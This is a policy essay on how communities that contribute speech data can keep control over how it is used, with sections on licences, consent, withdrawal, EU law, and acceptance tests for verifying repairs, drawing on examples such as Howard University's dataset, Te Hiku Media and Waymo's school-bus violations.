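
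## Who should own the data and decide how it is used?

A group can share recordings and still keep some control over them if everyone who receives them must sign a contract. Such contracts differ in who owns the data, who gets it first, what users may not do with it and who can enforce the terms. Ownership alone does not guarantee control. Five African universities and organisations kept full ownership of the speech they collected for *WAXAL* (2026), a dataset in many African languages, but they agreed to make it openly accessible, so they have little say over who uses it.

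### Four ways to hold speech data

The table compares four arrangements that let speakers keep more control than that. In each, the body that holds the data also enforces the terms, and the speakers have to rely on it.

| What it covers | Holder | First users | Main limits on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 hours of African American English | Howard University | Google and historically Black colleges | No access yet outside those colleges |
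| 1,090 hours from people with speech disabilities | University of Illinois | Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | No identifying speakers or passing the data on |
| Software built from Māori recordings | Te Hiku Media, which belongs to five tribes | Te Hiku Media | No surveillance, tracking or mining of Māori data |
| 10 hours of isiXhosa, a South African language | The dataset's makers | Researchers and African companies | Other companies must pay |

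Google had good reason to offer Howard, a historically Black university in Washington, favourable terms. Black users often change how they speak so that voice products will understand them, according to Heldreth (2023) in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*. Recordings from Google's products therefore contained little natural African American English. Howard's researchers held eight public events around the country, then asked people who signed up to answer ten questions a day for three weeks, according to Howard University's *Howard Researcher Lucretia Williams and Industry Partners Explore Artificial Intelligence's Bias*. Many of the questions were deliberately informal. The partnership, called Project Elevate Black Voices, produced a dataset that includes speakers from 32 states.

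Howard University owns the dataset and decides who else may have it. Google paid for the work and got a licence to use the recordings commercially, so Howard mostly controls access for everyone except Google. In April 2025 Howard said the data would be public that month, but when it released the data in June, only researchers and institutions in the network of historically Black colleges could have it. Howard put off deciding about anyone else. This gives Black researchers a head start, but it also prevents Google's competitors from using the recordings to make their own products recognise Black users' speech better. Howard and Google published no error rates when they announced the dataset, so outsiders can't tell how much Black users have gained from it so far.

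The Speech Accessibility Project gives its recordings first to the five companies that fund it. Anyone else can apply with a one-page proposal and a signed agreement, and about 65 organisations now use the data, according to the project's *Conduct research through the project*. Users may build commercial products. They promise to protect the recordings from theft, not to try to identify speakers, and to delete the recordings of anyone who withdraws if the project tells them to. The project also withholds each speaker's age, gender and race. This makes speakers harder to identify, but it prevents developers from checking whether their software works less well for, say, Black people with Parkinson's disease.

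Early access for funders seems to have helped contributors in at least one case, since Microsoft used the recordings in its commercial speech service. The Speech Accessibility Project's *Frequently asked questions* says that each funder is committed to improving its own products with the data, but gives no deadline. Disability organisations help to recruit speakers, review the consent process and suggest improvements, but they do not control how the data is used. If a funder broke the agreement, the university would have to act against a company that pays for the project.

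Te Hiku Media, the broadcaster behind the 300 hours of Māori recordings, keeps tighter control. *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024) describes Te Hiku's "kaitiakitanga", or guardianship, licence. Outside developers can use Te Hiku's language software only after signing a binding agreement not to use it for surveillance, tracking people, collecting or mining Māori data, or anything else that conflicts with Māori control of Māori data.

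The licence is easier to enforce than most because it covers an online service. A developer sends in a recording and gets back a result, without receiving the recordings that Te Hiku trained the software on. If the developer breaks the rules, Te Hiku can presumably cut off access without going to court. The tools seem to work well. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025) gives the transcription software's accuracy as 92%. But a company that wants to repair its own speech recogniser needs training data, which a service like this doesn't supply.

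Te Hiku's services also differ in who acts as guardian of the data. Under the *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, people who send data to the service remain the guardians of that data and choose whether Te Hiku may use it for improvements. In Rongo, Te Hiku's pronunciation app, Te Hiku Media is the guardian of whatever users share and may use it to train its models.

### A licence that charges foreign companies

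The isiXhosa dataset is a trial of a licence meant to fund further recording. Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Esethu Framework* that open licences assume everyone is equally able to use the data, when in practice well-funded foreign companies benefit most. Their Esethu licence therefore lets anyone use the recordings for research and waives the commercial fee for African companies. Other companies must pay, and the dataset's makers must spend the proceeds on recording more isiXhosa or another African language.

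They count a company as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African. The second rule includes Africans abroad, but a foreign firm might be able to restructure itself to avoid the fee.

Fine-tuning an existing speech recognition model on the recordings reduced its word error rate by about an eighth, from 35.6% to 31.0%. But the test contained only 40 minutes of speech from two people, and 31.0% was the best result from three lengths of training, so the true improvement could easily be smaller.

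Rajab and colleagues are much too optimistic about the money. They project that fees could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1% of what the original dataset cost to make and grows by 20% each quarter. As a share of the original cost, a year's revenue would then be

$$3 \times (1 + 1.2 + 1.2^2 + 1.2^3)\% \approx 16\%$$

At the original cost per hour, that would pay for less than two more hours of speech. Recording would have to become much cheaper for the projection to come true.

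A company may also have little reason to pay. Rajab and colleagues count about 61 hours of publicly available isiXhosa speech, and they have released their own fine-tuned models publicly. Unless those models carry the same restrictions as the recordings, a foreign company could use them to get much of the benefit without paying the fee. A licence would be safer if it covered the use of models as well as data.

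### Who can enforce the terms?

None of the four holders appears to have taken anyone to court over its terms, so it is hard to know whether courts would enforce them. A contract mainly binds the people who sign it, and someone who copies Māori speech from a website has signed nothing. Kukutai notes that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective privacy. She concludes that the best defence against misuse may be Māori communities themselves.

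Native American tribes have a similar problem. Running Wolf, who works on speech recognition for Native American languages, told Context that a tribe's authority covers only work done within its borders. He said that companies have no legal duty to pay communities for their data, and that many communities refuse to work with certain large corporations.

It is often harder to check that someone has kept a promise than to write the promise down. The Language Bank of Finland deals with this better than most. Its *LICENSE Commercial use* requires a company to delete the recordings when its licence expires and to document the deletion, and the Language Bank can demand to see the documentation. A company could still lie, but it would have to falsify that documentation.

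Terms for using data can also cover results. RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, published conditions for the use of its old recordings in Māori language tools. One condition requires a review of whether the tools have become better at handling dialects and transcribing names that people no longer use. Most of the other terms described here restrict what users may do with the data, and a company could obey them all without improving anything for the speakers.

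### What people who stutter asked for

Li and colleagues provide the best evidence on which terms contributors care about. They interviewed eight advocates, six of whom stutter, and used the answers to design a survey. 149 people completed it, 83 in China and 66 in the United States. They rated each item from 1 to 5. Higher numbers in the table mean people found an item more important or a use more acceptable.

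| Average rating | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of knowing who has access | 4.30 | 4.27 |
| Importance of regular updates on results | 4.48 | 3.59 |
| Importance of anonymising the recordings | 4.33 | 3.65 |
| Importance of payment | 3.37 | 2.67 |
| Importance of an easy way to delete recordings | 4.22 | 4.12 |
| Acceptability of use to improve technology | 4.52 | 4.32 |
| Acceptability of use in commercial products | 4.31 | 3.20 |

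People in both countries cared a lot about who had their recordings and being able to delete them. Updates mattered much more in China. Payment came last among the reasons to contribute, but that is weak evidence that projects don't need to pay contributors. Li and colleagues recruited respondents through stuttering organisations and paid them $10 or 20 yuan, so they probably missed people who would contribute mainly for the money.

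The Chinese respondents were far more willing than the Americans to accept commercial use. Age may be part of the reason, because nearly two-thirds of the Chinese respondents were aged 25 to 34, compared with 29% of the Americans. Respondents in both countries were happier to give recordings to universities and stuttering charities than to companies. A university or charity could hold the recordings and let companies use them on strict terms, which would fit these answers fairly well.

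An important limitation of the survey is that respondents didn't have to choose between competing goals. They could rate both strict screening and fast improvement of technology as very important, but in practice screening takes time and keeps some developers out. A better survey might ask people whether they would accept a two-year delay in return for a right to veto commercial uses.

### Consent in tiers

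Tiered consent replaces the single yes or no of an ordinary consent form with separate choices. One of the advocates, who runs a university stuttering laboratory, suggested letting people contribute either both audio and video to an open database or only audio. People could also consent separately to the use of their data in academic research, its use in commercial products, its publication, and the imitation of their voice.

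Asking for consent to research use and commercial use separately can produce more data and give contributors more control. Suppose 100 people are willing to record themselves, and 90 would accept research use but only 60 would also accept commercial use. If the form asks for both together and everyone answers honestly, it yields 60 recordings. If it asks about each use separately, researchers get 90 recordings and companies still get 60.

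The steward then has to record each person's choices and prepare a different version of the dataset for each kind of user. Tiers may also fail to restrict models trained on the data. A university might train a model on recordings that people gave only for research, then publish the model, and a company could build it into a product without accessing the recordings. To prevent this, the form and the licence both have to cover models.

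### What happens when a contributor withdraws?

People can change their minds once they see how their recordings are being used. The professor who helps run a database of disfluent speech told Li and colleagues that one contributor asked her years later to remove a recording, and she did. A steward can usually delete its own copy easily, but getting other people's copies deleted is harder.

If someone leaves the Speech Accessibility Project, staff email the data's users and tell them to remove that person's recordings, according to the project's *FAQ on using our data*. PhysioNet's *Bridge2AI Voice Registered Access Agreement*, which covers voice data linked to health information, requires users to destroy the data immediately if the provider asks. They may keep copies only for purposes such as audits and legal compliance.

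Even if every user complies, models already trained on the recordings stay the same. Machine unlearning means trying to remove the influence of particular examples from a model without retraining it from scratch. One reliable method divides the training data into, say, ten parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. If a contributor withdraws, the developer has to retrain only the model that used their data. But the developer must plan for this in advance, and ten models trained on small parts of the data may be less accurate than one trained on all of it.

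Other methods adjust the finished model directly. They are faster, but it is hard to verify that they have worked, and researchers have often recovered supposedly forgotten material from language models with a little extra training. Removing one voice among a thousand is especially hard to verify, because a speech recogniser would behave almost identically with or without it. Leaving that voice's influence in a recogniser may therefore do the person little harm, but a speech generator that can imitate their voice is more worrying.

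Withdrawal is more practical if the developer uses contributors' recordings only for fine-tuning. When someone withdraws, the developer can fine-tune the original model again without that person's recordings, which takes far less computing than training a new model from scratch. Rajab and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters on the isiXhosa recordings, so they could redo that step relatively easily. A contributor could reasonably ask a developer to promise to do this and to replace the old version by a set date. Without that promise, the consent form should say plainly that withdrawal won't affect models already trained.

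### What does the law allow?

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars developers from using data about health, ethnic origin, sexual orientation and some other sensitive subjects unless an exception applies. For volunteers, the obvious exception is explicit consent. A recording labelled as coming from someone who stutters probably counts as health data. Contributors can withdraw their consent at any time, but withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses unlawful, so it doesn't by itself settle what should happen to a model already trained on their data.

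The EU's 2024 AI Act created a narrow exception that let developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They had to show that other data, including artificial data, wouldn't work. They also had to restrict access, keep the data from other organisations and delete it once they had corrected the bias.

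That exception was little use to the projects described here, so they need consent. Ordinary dictation software generally isn't high-risk under the Act, and a dataset that a steward shares with dozens of companies would break the ban on passing data to others. The exception matters more for a company that wants to use sensitive data it already has about its customers.

The law is changing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and the AI Act (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The proposal would have extended the bias exception to AI systems that aren't high-risk. The European Parliament approved a version of the AI Act changes in June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member governments, gave its final approval later that month (EUbusiness, 2026, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on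 artificial intelligence*). Developers therefore have to check the amended text before relying on the 2024 conditions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the changes are more cosmetic than real and have mainly bought the EU time.

The GDPR changes aren't law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 the EU member governments agreed on a negotiating position that would make it easier to train AI on personal data. If companies can lawfully use more of the data they already hold, they may have less reason to accept a group's conditions. But Google's experience suggests that this data can be a poor substitute for what the group could supply, because people may change how they speak to a product that works badly for them, or stop using it.

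Like Sony's face dataset, the Speech Accessibility Project excludes people in some states with strict privacy laws. It doesn't accept residents of Illinois, Washington or Texas, so the University of Illinois can't record people in its own state. Those residents can still benefit from better speech recognition, but they can't earn the $180 that other participants receive, and the dataset may contain fewer people with Texan accents.

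### Can a steward speak for everyone?

A steward may not represent the people whose data it holds. Howard has a strong claim to look after recordings of African American English, since members of the community led the project and the university has long studied the dialect. This is unusual in the field. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of research on such speech, found that community consent and participation in governance remain underdeveloped. But a contributor in another state who wants the data to go to every company, or to none, can't vote Howard out. Esethu has the same weakness. Rajab and colleagues say ownership should stay with native speakers, but they also describe the dataset's makers as its stewards, and their published terms don't give the eight speakers a vote.

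It isn't always obvious who should have a vote. 1News' *What is real?* (2025) describes an AI-generated voice that speaks a regional dialect of Māori. Its maker said that under New Zealand law the speaker gives up the right to the voice, but from a Māori point of view the voice also belongs to a community. He planned to discuss it with three tribes. If the speaker agreed but one of the tribes objected, someone would have to decide whose answer counted.

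Small organisations also struggle with the legal work. One advocate whom Li and colleagues interviewed makes a podcast and a documentary about stuttering, using a release form adapted from a friend's. She is personally liable if something goes wrong, because she hasn't yet had the money or time to set up a company. The organisers of the Chinese stuttering dataset needed almost a year and considerable legal help to share it with researchers abroad. Standard licences could spare other groups some of this work, and in *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku recommends a guide to writing one. A group using a template would still have to decide which uses to forbid, and find the money for a lawyer when somebody breaks the rules.

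Restrictions also have a drawback, because developers excluded by a licence can't use the data to fix their products. This is the best argument for open release, and it is strongest when a group's main problem is that nobody builds anything for it. But the lack of a suitable licence can also keep data out of use. Rajab and colleagues mention a project that collected more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations, but didn't release them because it could find no licence that would benefit the people who made them. The Speech Accessibility Project's agreement looks like a sensible compromise for recordings of disabled people, since it forbids the most obvious abuses and still has dozens of users. For queer speech or sacred knowledge, a group might reasonably accept far fewer users.

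Finally, many contributors may not want to govern anything. Only a few of the advocates Li and colleagues interviewed had previously had the time or capacity to engage with data governance, and they were prominent organisers. Someone who gives an hour of recorded speech may be glad to know who has it and how to delete it, but not want to read data requests every month. A steward could handle routine requests itself, publish a list of everyone it approves, and pay a small panel of contributors to decide on new kinds of use. The panel should be able to refuse any new use, including one proposed by the company that funds the project.

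## How can contributors check that the harm has stopped?

A data steward can tell contributors who has their recordings, but usually not whether the system now works for people like them. The developer knows more, but it chooses what to measure and when to announce a fix. On the first day of a rollout that took almost two weeks, Waymo told the Austin school district that updates were in place. Sometimes a developer has no good evidence. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused IntelliVision, a face recognition company, of advertising its software as free of racial and gender bias without the evidence to support that claim.

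Before contributors hand over data, they can protect themselves by agreeing with the other side on an acceptance test, which determines whether the fix has worked. Buyers of machinery and custom software use such tests to decide whether to pay. A group that gives its data away has no payment to withhold, so it has to negotiate some other consequence if the fix fails the test.

### What the test has to specify

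The measure should count the harm itself. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, Waymo said it had no reports of collisions and that the sensors its cars use to avoid people kept working while the cars drove past stopped school buses. Counting collisions would therefore have missed the illegal passes. A better measure is the number of illegal passes divided by the number of stopped buses the cars encountered. For speech recognition, the word error rate is a reasonable start, but someone phoning a bank mostly cares whether the call succeeds, so a group might count failed calls too.

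The agreement also needs a threshold. Waymo's own standard, being better than human drivers, is hard to check because nobody knows how often humans fail. Education Week cites a survey-based estimate that American drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year, but the estimate doesn't include how often they stop. A fixed limit, such as one illegal pass per 1,000 encounters, is easier to enforce. The district might also want to limit the total number of illegal passes. Claims Journal mentions reports that Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold to 20,000 cars, which could mean five times as many illegal passes at the same rate per encounter.

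Test conditions should include the situations in which the system failed, such as a bus on a four-lane road with other cars passing it. They should also cover the whole service, because the wrong answer on East Oltorf Street came from a remote assistant and a test of the software alone would have missed it. Tests of a speech recogniser should use new speakers saying new sentences over an ordinary phone line.

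Someone then has to run the test, which in Austin would have required data from both the district and Waymo. The district's cameras recorded the passes, and Waymo's logs should show how many stopped buses its cars encountered. The district could have lent its buses on condition that Waymo reported that number every month. If Waymo wanted to keep its logs private, a university could have combined the two sets of data.

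Finally, the agreement has to say what happens if the system fails. The developer might get a deadline for a second attempt, lose the right to use the data, or have to stop using the system in the situations it handles badly. But if a car is kept off the road when school buses are running, the developer can't show that it has improved. One solution is to test it with a human safety driver and count every intervention near a bus as a failure. The developer should also repeat the test after major updates, since the fault that Waymo diagnosed in 2025 came with a new software release.

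### How many clean encounters are enough?

Suppose a car fails in a fraction $p$ of its encounters with stopped buses, and each encounter is independent of the others. The chance of $n$ clean encounters in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

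The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and $3/n$ is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. So 300 clean encounters support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%. Ten clean passes in a car park support only a claim that it is below about 26%. (For so few encounters the exact formula is better than $3/n$, which gives 30%.)

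Checking for very rare harms requires enormous samples. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock used the same formula to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. They would have to travel 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night about 12.5 years. At the two million miles a week that Waymo's cars were covering in October 2025, it would take a little over two and a half years.

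Supporting a failure limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 encounters if there are no failures, 4,700 if there is one, and 6,300 if there are two. The two sides have to agree on the number of encounters and permitted failures beforehand, or a developer can keep extending the test until the figures look good. Retries cause a similar problem. A system that fails exactly 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a failure, so in 14 attempts it has about an even chance of passing at least once.

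Developers can reasonably object that a test allowing no failures will often reject good systems. A car that fails in 0.03% of encounters is well within a limit of 0.1%, but it would pass the 3,000-encounter test only about 41% of the time. It would pass a test allowing up to four failures in 10,000 encounters about 82% of the time, and that test would be at least as hard for bad systems to pass. But each failure is a car illegally passing a school bus, so a longer test that tolerates some failures is much easier to justify in simulation or with a safety driver than with empty cars near real children.

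The failure rate can also be low overall but high in a subgroup. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule of three also works for subgroups. If only 60 of 3,000 clean encounters happened in the dark, the upper limit on the failure rate in the dark is 3/60, or 5%. Similarly, if 60 people who stutter all complete a phone call, up to 5% of people who stutter may still be unable to, however many calls each of the 60 makes.

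### "No citations since March"

Waymo said in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March. The rule of three works for weeks as well as encounters, if violations occur at a steady average rate. About twenty school weeks had passed since the last publicly known violation, so the upper limit is 3/20, or 0.15 violations a week, which is a tenth of the rate the school district complained about in 2025. Counting all 32 calendar weeks would give a limit of 0.09, which is too low because few school buses run in the summer.

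Starting the count just after the last violation does little harm here, because Waymo was responding to a regulator's announcement and didn't choose the end date. Cherry-picking would be a bigger concern if a company waited for a long clean run and then announced it.

The claim lacks the number of encounters. If Waymo's cars met 50 stopped buses a week in places where they could get a citation, twenty weeks would give 1,000 encounters and an upper limit of 0.3%. If they met 500 a week, the limit would be 0.03%. (The 50 and 500 are invented.) The tenfold improvement on the old rate holds in either case, provided the cars met buses about as often as before. If Waymo had started steering its cars away from school routes, citations would have fallen without the cars getting any better at handling a stopped bus. Children would still be safer, but only while Waymo kept avoiding those routes.

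Citations also miss some violations. If only a share $d$ of illegal passes leads to a citation, the limit on the true failure rate becomes

$$\frac{3}{d \times n}$$

so it doubles if half of the passes go unpunished. In Austin $d$ may be fairly high, but in a city without bus cameras it could be close to zero, and a clean record there would mean very little. Medicine has the same problem. Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007), in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, advise reviewers to ask how rigorously a study looked for side effects, because studies that actively check for them find substantially more than studies that wait for reports.

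Waymo's claim is therefore encouraging if complete, but it would be much more useful if Waymo also reported how many encounters occurred in each city and how many buses there have cameras.

### Keeping the test secret

A group that supplies speech data can make its own acceptance test by withholding some recordings. It should withhold every recording of certain speakers and of certain sentences, which reduces the system's accuracy only slightly. In the earlier invented example of a speech recogniser, withholding 13 of 64 hours of stuttered speech would raise the error rate from 13.0% to 13.6%.

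The Speech Accessibility Project withheld two sets of recordings from the teams in its first competition. Both sets had a mix of conditions similar to that in the training data. Teams got their score on the first set as soon as they submitted an entry. Scores on the second set decided the two $5,000 prizes, and the project published those scores only after the competition closed.

The second set was needed because developers can learn about a test from their scores even when the recordings stay hidden. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a recogniser, and chance moves each score up or down by about half a percentage point. The best of the 20 will look almost a full point better than it is. A developer that picks that version has partly fitted its system to the test, perhaps unintentionally. Scoring the chosen version once on the second set removes the advantage.

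An outside tester can't always keep the recordings secret from the developer. A commercial recogniser usually runs on the developer's servers, so the tester has to send the recordings there, and the developer could store them and train on them later. The agreement can forbid that, but the group would find a breach hard to detect. Recording a few new speakers for each round is safer, as is having the developer install its model on a computer the tester controls. Large companies may refuse to install their most valuable models this way.

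The group doesn't have to run the test itself. A university may have better equipment and be harder to accuse of bias. But whoever holds the test set should be free to publish a bad result, and a body that depends on the developer for money may hesitate to do so.

### What happened after Gender Shades?

The best-known evidence that outside testing leads to repairs comes from Gender Shades, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The audit used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the test again and added two companies. The table gives error rates for darker-skinned women.

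| Company | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit had released improved versions, while Amazon and Kairos had error rates like those the other three had in that audit. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that public criticism prompted the repairs. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they may have been improving too. Raji and Buolamwini also reused the same photographs, so some of the improvement may have been specific to that test.

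Someone outside the company should repeat the test, because a company's figure can be far from an outsider's. IBM had promised an almost tenfold improvement, but the retest found about half as many errors as before. This isn't evidence of dishonesty, since IBM had used its own photographs and differences in scoring may explain part of the gap.

Later tests found that the repairs had been narrow. In 2020 Raji, Gebru and others warned that companies tend to improve on the task and groups an audit covers, and found that gaps remained in other tasks. Software that guesses gender accurately can still wrongly match two different people. When the US government's standards agency tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019, many made this error 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white.

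IBM stopped offering general-purpose face recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the feature that guessed gender.

### Who can force a repair?

An acceptance test in a signed contract gives contributors a basis for a legal claim if the system fails the test. Without such a test, they depend on public authorities, whose powers vary a lot.

Police can fine a driverless-car company, but the fines are small. Bot Mutiny puts the fine for a school bus violation in Austin at $300, so the 24 violations the school district had listed by mid-January would have cost Waymo $7,200.

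NHTSA can demand information, and Waymo risked fines of nearly $28,000 a day if it didn't answer the agency's questions in December 2025, according to Newser's *Feds Probe Waymo Robotaxis' Behavior Around School Buses* (2025). If NHTSA finds a safety defect, it can order a recall, and the manufacturer has to fix the defect at its own expense. A recall query like the one it opened in November 2026 can lead to a new or wider recall. But a software recall may not take any cars off the road, and it doesn't compensate anyone the defect endangered. St-Pierre reports that Waymo would welcome further discussion of how recalls should work for software that a company can keep updating.

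The NTSB can't order anything, but it lists the school district as a party to its investigation, alongside Waymo. The district can therefore supply evidence and propose conclusions. Contributors to a dataset rarely have such a role in an investigation of the developer.

The state has most of the power to stop the cars in Austin. Since 2026, Texas has required driverless-car companies to hold an authorisation, which its motor vehicle department can suspend or restrict if the cars endanger the public.

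Incident-reporting rules can help people discover failures, but they often cover too little. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, so the rule doesn't cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but mainly for high-risk systems, so it wouldn't cover most failures of dictation software.

The FTC can act against companies that deceive people or treat them unfairly, and it has made several delete models as well as data. In 2021 it did this to Everalbum, a photo storage app that had misled users about face recognition. Another was WW, formerly Weight Watchers, which had collected children's data without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete customers' images and any models built on them, and to stop using face recognition for surveillance for five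 years. Its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. In Europe, data protection authorities can also order a company to delete an unlawfully trained model.

These orders could help contributors whose recordings a developer used in ways they hadn't agreed to. They would be a poor remedy for a fix that doesn't work, and they might do harm. If a developer has to delete the only speech recogniser that works for people who stutter, its users lose it. A contract can avoid this by requiring the developer to retrain the model on permitted data by a set date, and to delete the old one only when the replacement is ready. If the misuse is serious, such as imitating their voices, contributors may prefer immediate deletion.

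### A working fix may not be all that is owed

Even a fix that passes its acceptance test does nothing for someone who has already lost a job because software garbled an interview.

Margaret Walker's account of reparations focuses less on undoing the past than on ending the neglect or contempt that victims face. As Chandhiramowuli and colleagues summarise it, those responsible must acknowledge the insult as well as the harm, and accept that the victim deserves repair as a matter of justice. By that standard, a developer that thanks a community for its "collaboration" but never mentions the failure still owes it an acknowledgement, even if the fix works.

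Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang apply similar ideas to software, under the name "algorithmic reparation". They object to fairness methods that treat everyone alike, as if they had all started from the same position. They want developers to build systems that redress earlier disadvantage, and to abandon some systems. This standard is more demanding than equal error rates and harder to turn into a test. For a speech recogniser, it might mean fixing errors for people who stutter before making small improvements for everybody else. In software that ranks job applicants, favouring one group could break discrimination law in some countries.

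Two sets of United Nations principles are useful as checklists. The 2005 principles on remedy and reparation list restoring what victims had, compensation, rehabilitation, "satisfaction" (which includes public acknowledgement and apology) and guarantees that the harm won't happen again. They were written for gross human rights violations, so most AI failures fall well outside them. The 2011 principles on business and human rights are more relevant. Under them, a company that has caused or contributed to harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in one, and its complaints process should be accessible, predictable and transparent. Neither set gives contributors a claim they can take to court.

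A fix is mainly a guarantee that the harm won't happen again. Paying contributors doesn't compensate for the harm already done, because the fee is for their work and many of the people harmed never contributed. In its 2024 settlement over a wrongful arrest, Detroit went further than a fix by paying the man $300,000 as well as changing its rules on face recognition.

Whether a failure creates this kind of debt depends on how serious the harm was, whether the company knew about it, and whether people could avoid the system. A small company whose new dictation app handles stuttering poorly may owe its users an honest warning and a serious attempt to improve it. An employer that keeps using the app to screen applicants after learning about the problem owes much more. When the harm is serious and continuing, the first obligation is often to stop using the system, without waiting for the new data.

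Companies may resist acknowledging a failure because someone could use the admission in court. One compromise is a factual statement of what went wrong, when, and how many people it affected. Waymo's recall report included some of these facts, but it was written for a regulator, not for families in Austin. Contributors should avoid bargaining away other people's claims to get a fix sooner. For example, a school district can lend buses without agreeing that the matter is closed.

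The table lists the terms that would have the most effect on whether a promised repair happens, and what each is meant to prevent.

| Term of the agreement | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| A measure of the harm itself, with the number of encounters or speakers | The developer reports whichever figure looks best |
| A threshold, a fixed number of trials and a limit on retries | A short run of luck passes for a repair |
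| Realistic conditions that include any human assistants | The system works in a car park and fails on the road |
| A secret test set that the group or a third party holds | The developer trains on the test |
| A new test after each major update | A later release brings the fault back |
| A deadline, and a pause or loss of data rights if the system fails | The developer fails the test and carries on |
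| Freedom to publish the results | A confidentiality clause hides a failed fix |
| Retraining by a set date if the developer misuses the data | The misuse continues, or deletion leaves users with nothing |
| A statement that helping doesn't settle past claims | The developer treats the fix as full compensation |
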